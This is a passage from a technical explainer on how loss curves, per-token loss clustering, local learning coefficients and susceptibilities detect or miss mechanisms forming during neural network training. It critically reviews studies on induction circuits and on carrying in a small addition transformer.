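# Mechanisms that loss-based signals miss during neural network training

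## What loss curves, learning coefficients and susceptibilities measure

A program trains a neural network by measuring how wrong the network's predictions are on a batch of examples (the loss), adjusting each of the network's numerical weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating these steps many thousands of times. Nobody specifies how the trained network should do its work, and researchers can't simply read its method off the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reconstruct this method by looking for mechanisms, which are parts of a trained network that carry out an identifiable computation, such as closing an open bracket or carrying a digit in an addition.

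In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, researchers usually look for mechanisms in attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and MLP layers, which transform the information at a single position. They call each of these blocks of weights a component, and they call a set of components that together implement a mechanism a circuit. The standard way to tie a component to a mechanism is ablation, which means removing the component's output and seeing how the predictions change.

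Ablation can only test which components support a behaviour that someone has already named, so mechanisms that nobody thought of stay undiscovered. Several groups have therefore proposed task-agnostic methods, which need no behaviour or task in advance. Some track the loss on each token through training, and others change the weights slightly and measure how the loss responds. These methods are attractive for their coverage, the share of a model's mechanisms that a method finds. The obvious way to test them is to check whether they detect a mechanism that researchers have already established by other means. Four signals can be tested this way: the mean loss curve, the loss curves of individual tokens, the local learning coefficient and the susceptibilities. Each measures something different and can miss a mechanism for a different reason.

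### The loss on one token and the loss on average

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x, the model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every token y in its vocabulary. The per-token loss is −log p(y|x) for the token y that comes next. It is zero if the model was certain of y, about 0.69 if the model gave y an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gave y one chance in a hundred. The mean loss is the average per-token loss over a whole dataset, and it is the curve people usually plot to monitor training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) instead uses "per-token loss" for an average over many texts at one position in the context, which mixes easy tokens with hard ones.

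Averaging the loss over all tokens hides skills that affect only a few of them. If a new mechanism cuts the loss from 3 to 1 on ten tokens in every thousand, the mean loss falls by 0.02, which is easy to overlook on a curve that is still falling for other reasons. If the loss on ten other tokens in every thousand rises by the same amount over the same steps, the mean does not change.

The remedy is to track the loss on each token separately. A researcher saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive moments of training, and computes each token's loss at every checkpoint. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that tokens served by the same mechanism improve together when it forms. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tested an early version of this idea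 on LEGO, a synthetic reasoning dataset in which the skill behind every example is known. The researchers trained a model ten times on random mixtures of the skills, evaluated it on the validation examples at 120 checkpoints per run, and clustered the examples by these results. The clusters matched the true skills with an accuracy of 61.0 points, against 38.4 for the best method that clustered the examples by the model's internal representations. Training histories clearly worked better here, but the dataset was built from separable skills.

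*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clustered the exact loss curves of tokens in English text and recovered only one fairly simple skill, the continuation of nouns that span several tokens. It then applied POLCA, which splits each token's loss change into contributions along separate directions in weight space, and found abrupt improvements along single directions while the token's own loss curve stayed smooth. Because a token's loss change is the sum of these contributions, its loss curve can hide changes along individual directions, just as the mean loss can hide changes on individual tokens.

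### The local learning coefficient

A loss curve measures the network's performance at its current weights, while the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much room there is around those weights to change them without making the predictions noticeably worse. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's global quantity to the neighbourhood of a single trained network.

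Write w* for the trained weights, L(w) for the mean loss at weights w, and K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss of a nearby setting. Choose a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose excess loss stays below ε. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it does so as a power:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (The general formula has an extra factor, a power of −log ε, which does not affect what follows.)

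If the excess loss for a single weight u is K = u², it stays below ε when u lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If K = u⁴, the valley is flatter, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. If the network does not use u, K is zero for every value of u, so the whole neighbourhood stays within any tolerance and the LLC is 0. Contributions add up when directions do not interact. For example, K = u² + v² gives 1, and d ordinary quadratic directions give d/2, which is half the number of parameters and the classical measure of a model's complexity. The LLC therefore counts the weight directions that the data constrain, with flatter directions counting for less. Lau and colleagues also interpret it as a number of bits, since halving an already small tolerance requires specifying the weights with λ more bits of precision. *Understanding AI from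 the Inside* (2026), a recent review, associates a low value with "lower effective local complexity and higher degeneracy", where degeneracy means that the weights can vary with little or no change in loss.

The exponent doesn't measure steepness. K = 100u² has a much narrower valley than K = u², but both have an LLC of 1/2, so minima with the same LLC can have different loss curvature.

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling algorithm that starts at the trained weights and takes small noisy steps. One force pulls it towards low loss and another pulls it back to its starting point. The LLC estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps multiplied by a constant, so it is small when the loss is flat around the trained weights and large when the data constrain the weights in many directions.

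Almost all published LLC estimates have two limitations. The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, but researchers routinely apply the estimator in the middle of training, when the weights are still changing. For transformers, the true LLC is also unknown, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge both limitations in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, and trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values.

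The clearest example of what the LLC adds to a loss curve is a small language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained and three later studies reuse. It has about 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. It was trained on next-token prediction for about 50,000 steps, using part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training and used the plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages. They looked for what had changed inside the network in each stage only after they had defined the stages.

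Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which (bigrams). From then until about step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens. An induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text, formed over the next two stages, which ended at steps 8,500 and 17,000. Suppose a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" later appears again. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. An induction head in the second layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token, "Dr", and raises the probability of the token at that position, "Okafor". Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

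A loss curve alone could miss two of these changes. During the second stage, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the network's internal state, before the circuit measurably affected the outputs. During the third stage, the LLC fell, which suggests that the model became simpler in some respect as it improved. Hoogland and colleagues leave the reason open. They present the LLC as a substitute for progress measures, which track one particular mechanism as it forms and which researchers can construct only after they understand that mechanism. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages.

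A single learning coefficient for the whole network does not show which component changed. Wang and colleagues therefore defined a version for individual components, which applies the same estimator but perturbs only one component's weights. They computed it for the 16 attention heads of the same model through training and clustered the curves by shape. The clusters matched the head types that the researchers had assigned on separate evidence, mainly attention patterns and ablations: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which memorise frequent token combinations. In the second layer, heads with high values tended to have memorised more of these combinations, and heads with low values tended to follow short rules such as induction or bracket matching.

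The component LLC can also be estimated on a dataset other than the full training distribution. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical values on the full distribution, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. Ablation confirmed that this head handled more punctuation and special-character patterns. This is good evidence that the component LLC tracks real differences between heads, in a model small enough that every head had an interpretable role. It still gives only one number per head for each dataset, and the researcher has to choose the dataset.

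### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities go down to the level of single tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the idea from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility of a material is the response of its magnetisation to a weak external field. Their external field is a slight change in the data. They ask how the loss attributable to one component would respond if token y in context x became slightly more common in training, and they show that the answer is a covariance:

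χ = −Cov( φ_C , ℓ_xy − L )

The covariance is taken over slightly perturbed copies of the network, drawn with the same kind of sampling as the LLC estimate. The first factor, φ_C, is the rise in mean loss when only the weights of component C change. Its average over the copies is the component LLC, up to a constant. The second factor subtracts the mean loss L from ℓ_xy, the loss on token y in context x. A perturbation usually raises the loss on most tokens at once, so subtracting L leaves the effect specific to this token.

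In an invented example, three disturbances of one head raise the mean loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, while the loss on one token, minus the mean loss, is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The two quantities rise together, so their covariance is positive, and the minus sign makes the susceptibility negative. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than on others, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression, and they call the opposite case suppression. If the figures for another token are 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, the susceptibility is positive. This token becomes more probable as the damage raises the mean loss, as if the intact head had been holding it back. A token whose figure stays at 1.2 has a susceptibility of zero. Baker and colleagues apply these readings after subtracting each head's average over all tokens, so "expressed" strictly means expressed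 more than the typical token.

The computed susceptibility differs from a plain covariance in one respect. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the two averages. Here the average of the product and the average of φ_C are taken over disturbances of component C alone, but the average of ℓ_xy − L is taken over disturbances of the whole network. That last average is the same for every head, so it can raise or lower the susceptibilities of all heads together on a given token.

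### Finding a known circuit in the 3-million-parameter model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the model whose induction circuit Hoogland and colleagues had described. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including code, legal opinions, patents, emails and mathematics problems. They computed the susceptibility of every head for every token, giving a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then ran principal component analysis on each layer separately. This analysis finds the combination of columns along which the rows differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.

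The leading component accounted for 95.34% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1, and all heads contributed to it about equally. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated patterns were on its positive side, and word beginnings and spaces were on its negative side. Baker and colleagues interpret it as a trace of word segmentation, since a model has to learn where words begin and end. The average that all heads share may also contribute to this component.

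The second principal component separated the induction circuit from the rest of the network. It had positive weights on the circuit's five heads in this model (two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a current-token head) and negative weights on every other head. Among the tokens, it contrasted word endings with the continuations of repeated patterns. The circuit expressed those continuations, and the other heads tended to suppress them. Baker and colleagues also trained three more copies of the model from different random starting points. The same separation appeared in those copies, even though different heads had taken on the induction role, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

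Yet this component explained only 1.83% of the variance in susceptibilities in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1, even though it reflects the circuit that matters most for in-context learning in this model. With the leading component removed, it explained roughly two fifths of the remaining variance in each layer. The interpretation also relied on prior knowledge. The researchers had defined induction patterns beforehand as one of six token categories, and earlier work had identified the induction heads. Without this knowledge, an analyst would have had a direction that explained little variance, a split of the heads into two groups and a list of tokens, which is a promising lead that still needs explaining. The third component, which explained 0.73% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.11% in layer 1, overlapped with heads that ablation had linked to bracket matching, but Baker and colleagues describe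 the match as less clear.

They also checked whether susceptibilities add anything to measurements that take less compute. Across the heads and datasets they compared, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with its loss, or with the change in its loss after ablation of the head. In one sample of legal text, a repeated pattern stood out in the susceptibilities of a layer-1 head but was not visible in either of the other measurements. The susceptibilities therefore contain information that the loss does not. However, the low correlation with ablation could also count against them, because ablation is the usual evidence that a head matters for a token.

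Averaging can hide strong responses here too. For one head on general web text, the positive per-token susceptibilities summed to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. The average for that dataset was close to zero, even though the head responded strongly in both directions. Baker and colleagues compare this to the electric charge of ordinary matter, which is near zero because very large amounts of positive and negative charge cancel.

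In *Embryology of a Language Model*, the same group (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads together at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, and drew two-dimensional maps that place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. At step 900 the leading component accounted for 98.81% of the variance and the map was a thin, unsorted strip. By the end of training that share had fallen to 95.19% and tokens of the same kind were grouped together on the map. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, a measurable trace of the induction circuit.

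The average susceptibility of induction tokens had begun to rise slowly much earlier, at around step 2,000, when the heads of the circuit also began to feed into one another. This was thousands of steps before the model's in-context learning score changed much. However, the model was improving on short token sequences over those same steps, so the loss was changing too, and the rise doesn't show that susceptibilities respond to a circuit before it affects the loss.

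In the maps, spaces that follow a run of other spaces also formed an unexpected group, separate from the other tokens and ordered roughly by how many spaces came before. Wang and colleagues call this group the "spacing fin" and conclude that the model has some structure, possibly spread over many heads, that counts spaces. This is the best support so far for the claim that susceptibilities can reveal mechanisms without a prior hypothesis, but no one has yet explained how the counting works. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the fin is largely due to their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which had an unusually small vocabulary and left many spaces as separate tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to the larger Pythia-14M and finds 510 clusters of tokens. It also offers a theoretical reason for such clusters, which is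 that tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities.

Cost is one reason so few networks have been measured this way, since every component needs its own round of sampling. Computing the per-token susceptibilities for a single late checkpoint of the four small models occupied 16 high-end GPUs for about 50 hours each, and Baker and colleagues put the cost for one checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at around $5,000. They consider sampling quality the method's main limitation, because nobody yet understands well how the sampling settings affect the result.

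### Three conditions under which a loss does not move

People who say a mechanism is invisible to the loss may mean any of three things, and the four signals behave differently in each case.

The weakest sense in which loss can miss a mechanism is that the mean loss stays flat over some stretch of training. The loss on individual tokens may still rise or fall by amounts that cancel, and per-token curves show those changes.

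A stricter condition is that no token's loss changes, meaning that the model gives every actual next token the same probability throughout the stretch. Every per-token curve is then flat, and a clustering algorithm has no differences in shape to group them by. The LLC and the susceptibilities can still change, because they depend on the losses at nearby weights as well as at the network's current weights. In an example from Lau and colleagues, a network has two weights and an excess loss of K = u²v⁴. If its predictions are identical wherever K is zero, which is the case along both axes, the randomness of training can carry it along one axis from u = 0, v = 1 to u = v = 0 without changing any prediction. At the start, a small change in u raises the loss by about u² and a small change in v alone has no effect, so the LLC is 1/2. At the end, the LLC is 1/4. The susceptibility of u can change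 as well. At the start, disturbing u raises the loss, and the losses of individual tokens can covary with that increase. At the end, disturbing u alone has no effect, so its susceptibility is zero for every token.

That end point also illustrates the remaining condition, that no small disturbance of one component changes the mean loss. This condition concerns the neighbourhood of a single checkpoint, not change over time. When it holds, the component's loss change φ_C is zero across the whole cloud, so its susceptibility for every token and its component LLC are also zero, whatever the component does. In the example, this is true of u and v separately, but changing both at once raises the loss, so the LLC of the whole network is 1/4 rather than zero. Real networks come close to this condition through redundancy, when several components can do the same job and removing one barely changes the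 mean loss. The mean loss may have fallen steeply when such a mechanism formed, so a component can meet this condition at the final checkpoint even if every loss curve moved during training.

A susceptibility is also zero when φ_C varies but has no covariance with the token's loss relative to the mean. Suppose that moving a weight in either direction raises the mean loss equally, while the token's loss relative to the mean rises in one direction and falls by the same amount in the other. The weight affects the token, but the covariance over a symmetric cloud is zero. The definition forces a susceptibility to be zero only when the component is insensitive or this covariance is zero, so a susceptibility can be nonzero even when the loss curve is flat for the mean or for every token.

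In practice, insensitivity is a matter of degree, and the mean loss is nearly insensitive to rare mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism serves one token in 10,000, and a typical disturbance of one of its weight directions raises the loss on that token by 3. The mean loss then rises by 0.0003. With the sampling settings that Baker and colleagues used, the LLC estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss, so this direction contributes 0.009, compared with 0.5 for a direction that the data fully determine. The susceptibility on the rare token could still be sizeable relative to that of other tokens, because the token's own loss changes a lot. But researchers can measure it only if their sampling method happens to include that token in the probe data, the tokens on which they compute the signal.

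## Carrying in three-digit addition, a skill hidden by averaging

Suppose a network learns fifty skills, each of which lowers the loss by 2 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms) on a different 1% of tokens. Each skill forms within a hundred training steps, and the skills form at different times across a run of 10,000 steps. The mean loss falls by 1 nat in total, in fifty drops of 0.02. On a plot of the whole run, these drops look like one gentle slope, even though the loss on every affected token fell abruptly.

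Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, produced this effect with skills they defined themselves. They trained a network on 64 tasks at once. In each task the input was a random string of bits, and the correct answer depended on whether exactly one of two particular bits was a 1. Nothing in the input marked which two bits mattered. The loss on each task fell suddenly, usually earlier for tasks that came up more often, but the fall in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as on a typical task.

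Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code, and tracked the loss on individual validation tokens. They fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss curve. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function with a single drop between two plateaus, or a single rise for tokens that got worse. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real validation loss. The drops had much the same shape when aligned at their midpoints, so tokens differed mainly in when they improved. Fitting one sigmoid per token is a strong assumption because it captures the largest change in a curve and ignores any smaller ones.

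Neither study shows that researchers can identify skills from loss curves without listing them first. Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra tried to do this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, starting with three-digit addition, where they could label the skills and check their clusters against the labels.

### The addition model and its skills

The model is a transformer with three layers, four attention heads per layer and about 9 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps to add two three-digit numbers. The validation set has 1,250 sums. Each answer has four digits, the first of which may be zero, so the set has 5,000 output tokens. The paper describes recording the loss on each token every 20 steps, although its table of settings gives an interval of 5.

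Each output token has one label for its column and another for whether a 1 carries into that column from the right. Kangaslahti and colleagues give the example 907 + 526 = 1433. In the ones column, 7 + 6 makes 13, so a 1 carries into the tens. With that 1, the tens column adds up to 3, so nothing carries into the hundreds. In the hundreds column, 9 + 5 makes 14, so a 1 carries into the thousands. Only the tens and thousands digits of the answer therefore have the carry label.

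Over a third of all output tokens require carrying. With random digits, a 1 is carried into the tens column in 45% of sums, into the hundreds column in 49.5%, and into the thousands column in about half or more. So the simplest account of averaging, that a skill disappears from the mean because few tokens use it, can't explain why carrying is hard to see in this model.

Kangaslahti and colleagues took the labels from the arithmetic and did not look for a carrying circuit inside their network. Evidence that small transformers contain one comes from other addition models. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) divided carrying into adding the digits, checking whether the result reaches ten, finding where the 1 belongs and adding it. It traced each step to a particular part of two-layer models and found the same implementation in three-layer ones. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction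 in Transformers* (2024) trained 46 small models and gave causal evidence for an explicit carrying algorithm. Large pretrained models may work differently. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these models do arithmetic with heuristics tied to ranges of inputs and have no subcircuit dedicated to carries. A carrying mechanism is a reasonable assumption in a three-layer model trained only on addition, but nobody has confirmed it by ablation.

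### Why the tokens' own loss curves miss the carry

Kangaslahti and colleagues first clustered the 5,000 loss curves directly with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby curves and leaves outliers unassigned. It returned two clusters, which sorted the tokens largely by column. Columns are easy to tell apart because their loss curves differ a lot. For example, the thousands digit is always 0 or 1.

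A cluster's homogeneity for carrying is the fraction of its tokens that have the carry label. The best cluster reached 0.514, but a cluster that mixed tens and hundreds digits without regard to carrying would score about 0.47, so the clustering had found almost no sign of carrying. Even with the labels known, the loss curves of tokens with and without a carry were not clearly distinguishable within each column.

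Their explanation starts from a distinction in Michaud and colleagues' *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which borrows its terms from genetics. A token is monogenic if a single skill determines how well the model predicts it, and polygenic if several skills contribute. Michaud and colleagues observed that the loss on most natural-language tokens improves at several points as models grow, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic. A tens digit with a carry is also polygenic, because the network must both add the column and add the incoming 1. A clustering algorithm that puts each token into one cluster can group this digit with the other tens digits or with the other carries, but not with both.

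Minniti and colleagues built a case in which a polygenic loss curve is easy to read. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own bit problem with a shared one. On one task, the loss fell to a plateau at half a bit when the network learned the private part, then collapsed when it learned the shared part. The two steps are visible because the network learned the parts at well-separated times. If two skills form at nearly the same time, the steps merge and the curve looks as if the network learned a single skill.

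Carrying leaves a separate trace in some other models. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), column addition and carrying both improved quickly in the same phase of training, but the loss on cases that needed a carry lagged behind. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained a model to add numbers of up to four digits and write the answer backwards. The model learned the leading digit, which is the final carry, as a partial solution while the overall loss was still on a plateau. So the failure to see carries in per-token curves is specific to this model and clustering, and probably depends on how close together the skills form.

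### How POLCA divides up the loss

POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) extends a method from *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) that divides the change in mean loss among the network's individual weights. *LCA* showed that some entire layers raised the loss on balance during training. In POLCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues divide up the change in loss on each token rather than the change in mean loss, and they credit it to directions in weight space, along which many weights move together, rather than to single weights.

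They first chose the directions by computing the leading eigenvector of the Hessian every 200 steps, excluding the directions they already had. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss, and its leading eigenvector is the direction along which the loss curves most sharply. This gave 50 mutually perpendicular directions over the run. They reasoned that a sharply curved direction may mark a decision boundary. Because networks also tend to oscillate along such directions without learning anything, they discarded every direction along which the mean loss rose over the whole run.

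The next step is to allot each token's loss change to the directions. Write θ for the weights, b for one of the directions (a vector of length 1), and L(x) for the loss on token x. Between two checkpoints the weights move by Δθ, and the share of b is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ · ⟨b, Δθ⟩

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. If the weights move 0.1 along b and a token's loss has a slope of −3 in that direction, the token's loss falls by 0.3. For a token with a slope of +1, the same movement raises the loss by 0.1. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature. Summing the shares from the start of training gives what they call the projected loss, with one curve for every pair of token and direction.

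The shares would add up to the token's whole loss change (as far as the approximation holds) only if the directions spanned the entire space, and 50 directions can't span 9 million dimensions. Kangaslahti and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that most movement in training takes place in a small subspace.

Finally, POLCA clusters the projected loss curves separately for each direction. It first drops the tokens whose projected loss rises along that direction, then runs HDBSCAN on the rest. The same token can therefore belong to a cluster of thousands digits along one direction and a cluster of carries along another, which is how POLCA handles polygenic tokens.

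They also count "hidden breakthroughs". They find the moment of greatest acceleration in each curve, and call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if this moment comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the mean loss has already flattened.

| What they clustered | Highest carry homogeneity | Recall of that cluster | Share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
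| Change in that loss between checkpoints | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0 |
| LCA, 50 single weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| Squared gradient along the POLCA directions | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| POLCA along random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |

Recall is the fraction of carry tokens that the cluster contains, excluding tokens that HDBSCAN did not assign to a cluster. The best POLCA cluster is almost pure and contains nearly three quarters of the carries. The skills also appeared among the leading directions. The first yielded a nearly pure cluster of thousands digits, the second a cluster that was 90% carries, and the third a cluster of carries into the thousands column.

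### How well the carry result holds up

The comparison between 0.514 and 0.973 is uneven because both figures are maxima and POLCA has many more chances to reach a high one. Clustering the loss curves produces two clusters in all, while POLCA produces a new set for each direction. Chance alone does not explain the gap, however. If 150 clusters (three for each of 50 directions) each drew the minimum of 150 tokens at random from the tens and hundreds columns, the purest would be about 58% carries. The appendix of *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* also lists the three purest clusters for each method. POLCA's score 0.973, 0.946 and 0.903, so its top result is not an isolated one. LCA's score 0.792, 0.614 and 0.592, with as many attempts because it uses 50 single weights. Shuffling the carry labels and recomputing the maximum would have tested the role of chance more directly,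 but Kangaslahti and colleagues report no such check.

The filter is more suspect. Along an average direction, it removes 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens before clustering. Kangaslahti and colleagues take this as a sign that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens. But suppose that movement along some direction lowers the loss on tokens that need a carry and raises it on most others. The filter alone would then remove most non-carry tokens and leave a set rich in carries, whatever the shape of their curves. The cluster would still reflect something real about the network, but it would come from the sign of the loss change and have little to do with the timing of a breakthrough. Comparing the carry fraction before and after clustering would show how much each step contributes.

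Random directions also gave clusters of up to 90% carries. A random direction among 9 million dimensions is very unlikely to be where a network implements carrying. More plausibly, carry tokens have similar gradients across a great many weights, and almost any projection preserves some of that similarity. This weakens Kangaslahti and colleagues' hope that the direction of a breakthrough will reveal where in the weights the mechanism is. Using random directions would reduce the computation POLCA needs, since Hessian eigenvectors take a lot of compute for large models and random directions take almost none. However, random directions found far fewer hidden breakthroughs than eigenvectors did (3.1% of clusters, against 35.5%).

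The measure of hidden breakthroughs assigns a breakthrough date to every curve without testing whether a breakthrough occurred, because even a curve that declines gently throughout has a point of greatest acceleration. As printed, the formula also picks the largest upward bend, which is the end of the drop on a loss curve that drops and then levels off. Some of the clusters counted as late breakthroughs could therefore have begun to improve before step 1,000. The share of 0.355 is best read as the proportion of clusters in which something still changes along one direction after the mean loss has flattened.

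Kangaslahti and colleagues used labels to tune the method, choosing the clustering settings that performed best on the arithmetic task and preferring Hessian eigenvectors over several other bases for the same reason. This is ordinary practice when developing a method, but someone without labels could not do it, and could not tell which of dozens of clusters contained carries. The addition experiment shows that projected loss curves contain information about carrying that is harder to extract from the tokens' own loss curves, but it doesn't show that an analyst who had never heard of carrying would have discovered it.

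POLCA also needs closely spaced checkpoints, because its formula for a direction's share is accurate only when the weights move a little between checkpoints. Recording a small model every few steps is easy, but Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible for larger models, and that sparser checkpoints would leave less signal to cluster.

### English text and groups that pull in opposite directions

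To test natural language, they trained a three-layer model of about 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and tracked 12,600 validation tokens every 200 steps. Clustering the tokens by their own loss curves found only the noun continuations already mentioned and a group of padding tokens, which fill short texts out to a fixed length.

For POLCA, the researchers started with 30 directions and removed four along which the mean loss rose. No list of true skills exists for English, so they labelled the clusters automatically by part of speech, looking at each token and the three tokens before it. A label could use at most two parts of speech and had to cover at least 70% of the cluster. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster that qualified. The researchers then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre. One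 cluster contains commas after parenthetical phrases, another contains the word "of", and another contains proper nouns from foreign languages. Clusters of repeated line breaks appear along several directions.

These clusters are easier to interpret than the two from the loss curves, but the evidence for them is weaker than in the addition task. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label. The filter also removed an even larger share of tokens here, on average 6,656 of 12,600 per direction. A part-of-speech label describes which tokens a cluster contains, and that grouping need not correspond to any computation in the network. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that the labelling misses many kinds of skill that people could recognise, so the discarded directions may also contain skills.

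Along some directions they found pairs of clusters whose projected losses moved in opposite ways. In one pair, the first cluster contained appositive noun phrases, which rename what comes before them, as in "Lima, the capital of Peru". The second contained phrases that also follow a comma but do not rename anything, such as items in a list. The falls in one cluster's loss were generally larger than the rises in the other's. These movements partly cancel in the mean, so the mean understates how much the direction matters to each cluster. The effects are small, around a tenth of a nat on tokens whose full loss is several nats.

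Rosenfeld and Andrej Risteski had already studied this kind of opposition in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023). They found that different groups of examples oscillate along different directions during training, and that examples in the same group often share a recognisable feature. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra suggest that such oscillation reflects competition between skills that suit different parts of the data. The Wikipedia clusters fit this idea but can't establish it, since nobody has identified the two competing skills inside the network. The filter also limits what this method can reveal about opposition, because it discards tokens whose projected loss ends higher than it started, which are the tokens that a direction hurts most. Opposition between groups of tokens is distinct from opposition between components, such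 as the attention heads in GPT-2 small that push against each other on a single prediction.

### Related experiments from 2026

The 2026 studies that come closest to replicating this work test parts of it with other methods. The 1.5-billion-parameter run described above supports the claim about averaging across tokens, on real text and at a far larger scale. It provides no evidence about polygenic tokens, because its fitting procedure allows only one change per token. In that run, a single drop accounts for most of a typical curve, which is in some tension with the observation by Michaud and colleagues that most tokens improve at several points. Both findings can hold if most tokens have one large improvement and several small ones. A method like POLCA would then have to recover the small ones.

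Minniti and colleagues do allow for several skills per token. They trained a three-layer transformer on only 300 numbers to turn numerals into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". At a series of checkpoints, they estimated how much the training update lowered the loss on each predicted word, layer by layer. They then decomposed these estimates into groups of predictions that improved on a common schedule, allowing a prediction to belong to more than one group. This gave 13 candidate units. Three formed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others formed in separate bands between about step 250 and step 1,500. A smaller model they built from the units chose the same most likely word as the original in 84.7% of cases.

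This is a stronger test than finding a pure cluster, because the units had to reproduce the network's behaviour. But number naming, like addition, has a short and fully known procedure. Minniti and colleagues have not applied the method to natural language, and they note that others would still have to check whether the same units appear in repeated runs and whether intervening on the rebuilt model reveals mechanisms of the original. No published experiment has combined POLCA's treatment of polygenic tokens with a model of a billion parameters or more.

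### Verdict on the four signals

Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the mean loss throughout training, and it flattened at about step 1,000 without any feature that identified carrying. Over a third of tokens need a carry, so the mean must have fallen as the network learned to carry, but that drop is mixed with the improvement in plain column addition.

Per-token loss curves also missed carrying in a direct test with known labels. They separated the columns, but the best cluster for carrying was close to chance. Nobody has tried clustering the curves within one column, where differences between columns could not hide a difference due to carrying, or repeated the comparison over several training runs. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* found a lag between carrying and column addition, which suggests that such curves would be enough in some models.

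Nobody has estimated the local learning coefficient for this model. In principle it should rise as the data begin to constrain the weights that perform the carry, and carrying is common enough that rarity would not hide the increase. But the weights for column addition become constrained over much the same steps, so a single estimate for the whole network would combine the two increases. Estimates for individual components, on sums with and without carries, might separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such estimates take a lot of compute and that researchers have so far demonstrated them only on toy models, which would include this one.

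The susceptibilities are also untested, but there is a more specific reason to expect a signal from them, because tokens with identical loss curves can still have different susceptibilities. If particular heads or MLP layers handle the carry, as in the models that *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* examined, disturbing them should affect tokens that need a carry differently from other tokens. The experiment would involve 12 attention heads, three MLP layers and 5,000 already labeled tokens.

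## Modular addition, where a circuit forms before the loss shows it

When the three-layer network learned to carry, the loss on sums with a carry fell, but that fall was hard to separate from the others. A transformer that learns addition modulo a prime poses a harder problem, because its circuit forms over thousands of steps in which the training loss hardly changes. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130.

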